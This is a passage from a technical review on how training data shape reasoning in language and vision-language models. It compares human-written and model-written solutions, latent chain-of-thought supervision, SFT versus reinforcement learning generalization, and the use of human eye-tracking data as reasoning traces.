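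Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behavior that the model never shows. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

To test this explanation, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. After a small amount of SFT on these solutions, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. It improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples were filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so unlike the maze networks, it needed more than extra text.

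Those examples might just have taught Llama to play Countdown, so the researchers also tried general mathematical text from the web. They used a language model to rewrite two sets of documents, one rich in the four habits and one with few of them, as questions, thoughts and answers. Only the set rich in the habits brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

Human experts also use these habits, so the result is evidence that some human-like ways of solving problems are useful. But the researchers chose the habits because they help a model search for a solution, and did not compare them with equally useful habits that people lack. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backward faded. Both the reinforcement learning and the tests used Countdown, so the study shows what helps a model learn a task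 but doesn't test whether it generalizes to a different one.

### Solutions written by people and by models

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared people's written solutions with a model's as training examples. They recruited former mathematics competitors to solve 50 problems and record their thinking in detail. They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions and another on QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions to the same problems, and tested both on 256 competition problems.

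| Training examples | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ's reasoning, correct answers | 50 | 19.3% |
| QwQ's reasoning, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2% |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 10.0% |
| Solutions from a model without long reasoning | 2,499 | 12.3% |

The volunteers revised their solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait...", then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. None of these revisions raised accuracy above that of the first version. Removing such phrases from QwQ's solutions hardly affected accuracy (18.7%).

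Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions were hard to learn from because several people wrote them in different styles, and because people usually write up a solution after finding it, which hides the search and can put conclusions before the reasons for them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on only the final write-ups also made the model worse.

Another explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shape of Thought* by training smaller models on solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They measured closeness by the loss at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B, human solutions had a starting loss of 0.86, meaning the model gave each successive piece of text a probability of about 42% on average. The larger model's correct solutions had a starting loss of 0.57, which corresponds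 to an average probability of about 57%.

| Training solutions for Gemma-2-2B | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.86 | 17% |
| Written by the larger model, correct answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% deliberately flawed throughout | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed throughout | 0.59 | 14% |
| 100% deliberately flawed throughout | 0.59 | 8% |

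These are the best scores reached during each run, so they are somewhat inflated. They still show that a solution can have value even if its answer is wrong. The researchers read ten of the larger model's solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four had serious flaws. Solutions made entirely of bad reasoning had about the same starting loss as good ones but were far worse for training, so correctness still matters.

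To test closeness more directly, Chandra and colleagues had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. The 9B model did better with the paraphrases than with any other examples. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable, so it may have helped in other ways, such as by making the style more uniform.

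Other results also suggest that closeness is not enough. In Du and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-32B gained little from training on thousands of solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version of the same model. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) trained models on verified solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b to the same problems. The DeepSeek solutions produced a much lower training loss but worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Models trained on them tended to get stuck exploring redundant possibilities. Training on selected subsets of these solutions raised average accuracy by 3.6%. An example therefore has to be easy to learn from and show an efficient way of working.

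Human solutions can meet both conditions once a model rewrites them. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that experts write for human readers and leave out steps those readers can fill in. In the paper's method, the model expands each expert solution into a detailed trace in its own style, and training then focuses on the expert's insights. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the share of problems that models solved within 128 attempts by up to 31%, and the benefits extended to other domains.

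So people's ideas were useful, but the way they wrote them down was not. In all these comparisons, the human solutions also differed in their gaps, order or style, and changing those features changed the results even though the solutions still came from people. How the solutions are structured and how easy they are to learn from explain more of the differences than whether people wrote them.

### Supervising reasoning that is never written down

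Some models reason in a series of internal representations, called hidden states, instead of writing out steps. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to solve grade-school mathematics problems this way.

When the model had only answers to learn from, its hidden states made it no more accurate than answering immediately. The training signal reached mainly the first state and faded before the later ones.

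Chen and colleagues then used written steps to guide the hidden states. Training begins with written solutions and replaces one more step with hidden states at each stage. At stage k, the loss is

loss = −Σ_{j>k} log P(S_j | L_1, …, L_k, S_{k+1}, …, S_{j−1}) + λ Σ_{t≤k} align(L_t, S_t)

Here S_j is the j-th written step and L_t is the group of hidden states that replaces step t. The part before λ trains the hidden states to carry the information the model needs to write the remaining steps. The optional align term ties each group of hidden states to the step it replaced. One version pushes the hidden states toward the average of the numbers that represent the step's words. Another requires only that a separate decoder can reconstruct the step's text from the hidden states.

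| Reasoning | Supervision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | 18.7% |
| Hidden states | Answers | 18.3% |
| Hidden states | Remaining steps | 31.2% |
| Hidden states | Remaining steps, matching the average | 23.2% |
| Hidden states | Remaining steps, reconstructing the text | 39.1% |
| Written steps | Steps and answers | 43.1% |

Training with the same stages but no written steps reached only 18.7%, so the staged schedule alone did not produce the gain. As in the parity problem, intermediate labels let the model learn a task that it could not learn from answers alone. The labels worked best when they specified what information the hidden states should carry, but not the numerical values that represented it.

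GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so larger models may need less help. R1-Zero learned from answers alone, but it wrote out its reasoning and started from a base model that could already solve some of the problems.

### When the rules change

Most of these experiments tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two training methods on tasks whose rules had changed since training. In one task, a card game, the model uses each of four cards once to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

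Suppose the cards are a jack, an 8, a 4 and a 2. The training rule counts the jack as 10, so 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. The new rule counts it as 11, which makes that sum 25, and a correct answer is (11 − 8) × 4 × 2. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome, adapted much better than models trained with SFT, both to rule changes like this and to changed images in visual tasks. The models still needed some SFT first to make their answer format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

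Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the training prompts. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", but a test prompt might ask for the numbers 1 to 4. As SFT went on, accuracy under the new instructions usually fell to nearly zero. When the researchers scored the same kind of test by the original instructions, however, the models did almost as well as on ordinary puzzles. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore an instruction that never varied in training.

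The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they used many values for the face cards. SFT models then handled unfamiliar instructions far better, and their ordinary accuracy changed little. These examples contained only answers, so the improvement did not require supervising the reasoning.

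Reasoning examples helped with a different kind of shift, toward harder problems. In Sokoban, the models trained on 6-by-6 grids with one box and were tested on 10-by-10 grids and puzzles with two boxes. In the card game, the tests used larger numbers or a fifth card. Models trained only on answers did much worse on these problems, and adding reasoning traces to the training examples markedly improved performance. With both varied prompts and reasoning traces, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two tasks.

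This does not show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the traces came from a model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on each task. They kept only its correct attempts. SFT may just have passed on a procedure that reinforcement learning had found.

The fix may also not work everywhere. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that, on visual jigsaw puzzles, SFT usually generalized less well than reinforcement learning, even when the examples included reasoning. It also found that starting with SFT could make later reinforcement learning less effective. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap for vision-language models by filtering the SFT data.

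The choice of examples can still matter after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models trained on more or less varied solution approaches before the same reinforcement learning. The SFT examples covered difficulty levels 1 to 5, reinforcement learning went up to level 10, and the tests went up to level 15. OLMo3-7B did better at every level after training on the more varied approaches. On task types absent from its SFT examples, the share of problems it solved within eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher. Variety in how to solve a problem seems to help, although Du and colleagues suspected that variety in writing style had made their human solutions harder to learn from.

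## Copying human gaze in full or using it as a hint

A written solution usually leaves out where the person looked, such as which line of a chart they checked first. Eye tracking records this, along with repeated and wasted glances. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model should follow such recordings. They turned gaze into written reasoning for a model to imitate, whereas the video and robot studies used it as an attention loss.

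### From eye movements to reasoning traces

Fifty-eight people answered questions about charts, counted objects, or searched detailed pictures while an eye tracker recorded their gaze and a microphone recorded them thinking aloud. They could zoom in and mark objects they had already counted. This produced 7,109 trials, 6,411 for training and 698 for testing.

The eye tracker's software reduced each recording to a list of fixations, the points where the eyes paused. The list doesn't show why the person looked at each place. They may have found the target, ruled out a similar object, or gone back to check something. To supply the missing reasoning, the researchers had a large vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, write traces in which each step included the image coordinates of its evidence. For a question about two lines in a chart, a step might identify France as the blue line and give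 the legend's position. The researchers didn't give the model the correct answer. It wrote 25 traces for each trial, and they discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or too much repetition.

They compared six kinds of example:

- **Raw gaze:** all the person's fixations in order, with a transcript of their speech in between.
- **Every fixation:** the large model had to write a reasoning step for each fixation.
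- **Shuffled:** the same, but with fixations from a different trial.
- **Subset:** the large model chose which fixations to explain but could not add other locations.
- **Hint:** the large model could use fixations, ignore them or add other locations. Its instructions were to trust the image if the fixations disagreed with it.
- **No gaze:** the large model received only the image and the question.

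The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a version of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on each kind of example. All versions except the shuffled one then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and a format that included at least one location. This stage did not use gaze data, and the finished models received only an image and a question.

To measure human-likeness, the researchers blurred the locations in a model's trace into a map, q, and compared it with a person's fixations on the same image:

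score = (1/N) Σ_j log₂ [q(h_j) / u]

Here h_j is the j-th of N human fixations, and u is the value of a uniform map. A score of 1 means that the map's value where the person looked is typically twice u. Using half of a person's fixations to predict the other half gave a score of 1.97.

The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, two for each type of task. The first row is the model without any example traces.

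| Examples | Accuracy before RL | Human-likeness before RL | Accuracy after RL | Human-likeness after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 0.46 | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| Raw gaze | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Subset | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Hint | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |

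### What each comparison isolates

Copying gaze in full made the model more human-like but less accurate than training without gaze. The model trained on every fixation scored 8.3 points lower than the no-gaze model, and the one trained on raw gaze did worse than the untrained base model. Reinforcement learning narrowed these gaps, but both models still scored below one that skipped the examples and was trained only with reinforcement learning.

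Shuffling the fixations between images made them no longer human-like but didn't change the accuracy of the model trained to copy all of them. The problem seems to have been that the model had to write about every place on a long list. It often went back over earlier observations, became confused and got stuck in loops.

Letting the large model leave out fixations raised accuracy by 6.9 points, with gains on all six benchmarks. This comparison is fair because the large model wrote both kinds of trace in the same three stages, first describing each fixated region, then judging its relevance, and then writing the reasoning. The hint version scored another 2.5 points above the subset version, but this gain is harder to interpret. The large model could add locations in the hint version, but it also wrote those traces in a single stage, which may have produced better examples.

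Comparing the hint version with the no-gaze version is the best test of gaze itself, because the large model wrote both in one stage and the researchers filtered both in the same way. Before reinforcement learning, the hint version scored 1.1 points higher. Its advantage came mainly from visual search, where it scored 52.9% against 49.9%, and it had no advantage on charts. When the researchers supplied another trial's fixations as the hint, accuracy fell to 63.4%, so correct gaze may have carried some useful information. But the reported error estimates reflect three tests of each trained model, not repeated training, so a difference of one or two points might disappear in another training run. After reinforcement learning, the hint and no-gaze models tied.

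Most of the improvement over the base model needed no gaze. Imitating the large model's own traces raised accuracy from 55.5% to 64.2%.

The researchers repeated part of the comparison with two other models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. The hint again did best (43.6% for Gemma), followed by the subset (41.4%) and then every fixation (36.6%). These tests had no version without gaze, so they support using gaze loosely rather than strictly, but they don't show whether using gaze is better than not using it.

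### What the hint changed

After reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers and format, the hint model was still more human-like than the no-gaze model (1.15 against 0.99). The no-gaze model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.99 during that stage, so models can come to cite the places people look at just by learning to solve the problems.

The hint model's statements also matched the image more often than the no-gaze model's. For 1,500 questions, GPT-6.1-Sol, a language model, checked one location from each response and the statement attached to it. After reinforcement learning, the statement was supported and the location was on or near the right object in 74.9% of checks for the hint model, compared with 70.5% for the no-gaze model. Counting location alone, the figures were 84.1% and 79.8%. This gap is about the same size, so the improvement may lie mostly in where the model pointed.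 Two people who judged 100 of the outputs agreed with GPT-6.1-Sol's combined verdict on statement and location 86% and 84% of the time.

A person checking the hint model's work would therefore find its evidence in the right place slightly more often. This helps with oversight even though the model's accuracy was no higher.

The two models' traces also described different ways of working. The researchers followed Gandhi and colleagues in using a language model to count behaviors in the traces. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each behavior appeared in each model's traces than in the base model's.

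| Behavior | Hint | No gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring other parts of the image | +3.9 | +1.0 |
| Dividing the task into parts | +18.7 | −4.1 |
| Using a landmark to guide the search | +8.1 | −4.3 |
| Going back over earlier observations | +2.8 | +15.7 |
| Checking a result | −6.6 | +25.7 |

The hint model tended to look around before answering, while the no-gaze model answered sooner and then checked. The two models were equally accurate. The counts are based on what the traces describe, which may differ from what the models did internally.

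### Why copying every glance might hurt

Sarch and colleagues explain the failure of full copying much as critics of human guidance would. They say eye movements reflect limits on sight and memory that the model does not share. People reading a chart look back and forth between the lines and the labels, sometimes because they have forgotten a label. The model does not forget in this way, because everything it has written stays available to it.

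Other research supports the premise about people. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that saw an image sharply only around the points it chose to look at. They rewarded it when its description of the scene was close to one based on the fully sharp image. Without any gaze data, it learned to look at people, text and objects that someone was holding, much as 50 human viewers did. When the researchers made its peripheral vision much better or much worse than a person's, its choices became less human-like.

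Where people look also depends on their memory. *The World as an External Memory* describes people as trading the effort of memorizing for the effort of looking again. In *Eye movements reflect capacity-dependent organization of working memory*, Huang and Doeller (2026) asked people to remember three striped patches whose colors and stripe widths followed a hidden order. People with better memories tended to look at the patches in that order, while those with worse memories retraced it with their eyes after the patches had disappeared. Accuracy was 66% for people who could move their eyes and 55% for another group who had to keep looking at the center of the screen.

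But in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the gaze study, found that vision-language models such as GPT-4o did worst on the problems that took people longest. People counted overlapping shapes more slowly but still fairly accurately, while the models made many more mistakes. Models trained to reason in text counted separate shapes of different colors almost perfectly, but this training did not significantly help with overlapping ones. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) describes a search task that people made easier by narrowing it to some of the items, which the models failed to do. A model might therefore benefit from examining an image piece by piece, even if it does not need to copy every human glance.

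The gaze experiment also doesn't show that human limits on sight and memory caused the drop in accuracy. Shuffled fixations lowered accuracy just as much, even though they no longer reflected anyone's attempt to see or remember the image. Long, repetitive traces may be poor examples for a model to learn from. Repeating the comparison with a model that has human-like limits would test the role of those limits more directly, and Sarch and colleagues propose work of this kind.

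### How far the results reach

A large AI model interpreted each human fixation before the information reached the model in training. In the hint condition, it also determined whether to use the fixation. The benefits of the hint may depend on the large model's skill, since a weaker one might rely on gaze more or misread it more often.

The benchmarks are also a weak test of robustness. Most are new datasets, but they contain the same three types of task as the training data. Reinforcement learning also included problems from Visual Probe, the source of one of the six benchmarks. None of the tests changes the images to make a known shortcut fail, so the hint could still affect performance if the test data differed more from the training data.

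Finally, the human-likeness score depends on the coordinates a model writes, not on the parts of the image it uses, and the two can differ greatly. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) showed this in two models that zoom in on part of an image while reasoning. Replacing the enlarged part with the wrong region barely changed accuracy, while adding mistakes to the written reasoning changed it much more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reward that encouraged the models to zoom in but not to choose a useful region.

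The reward in the gaze study had a similar weakness, since it required the model to give a location but didn't require that location to be relevant. Sarch and colleagues show a few examples in which the hint model's internal attention fell near the coordinates as it wrote them, but this is weak evidence that the answer depended on those locations. They did not change the locations in a trace to see whether the answer changed too, so some of the gain in human-likeness could be surface mimicry.

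### Models that see only where they look

Hard-attention models have a limit closer to the human one because they receive an image as a series of small glimpses. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) trained one such model, EVA, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos. EVA takes 12 glimpses, each with a sharp 8-by-8 patch and a coarser view of the area around it. It learned where to look from rewards for naming the object correctly, without gaze data.

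The researchers compared its path with human eye movements. People mostly look at the center of these photos, so a model that looks only there can seem human-like. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, therefore introduced a score that subtracts what such a model would get. A perfect copy of a human path would score about 0.75, based on that paper's reference values.

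| Version | Accuracy | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a different, pretrained image network | 76.1% | 0.080 |
| EVA without the gate that controls how glimpses update its decision | 79.0% | 0.026 |
| EVA with only its image network added to the basic design | 70.0% | −0.023 |

Pan and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness, and the first two rows fit it. The earlier paper also found a trade-off. Its most accurate version had an accuracy of 65.3% and a human-likeness of 0.006, while its most human-like version had an accuracy of 58.5% and a human-likeness of 0.029. But the trade-off is not universal, because adding the gate improved both measures. All the human-likeness scores are far below 0.75, and the EVA results come from a single random seed.

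The path of EVA's glimpses appears to affect its answers. Shuffling the order of the glimpses while keeping their locations the same lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 71.3%. Making the model look only at the center lowered it to 57.6%.
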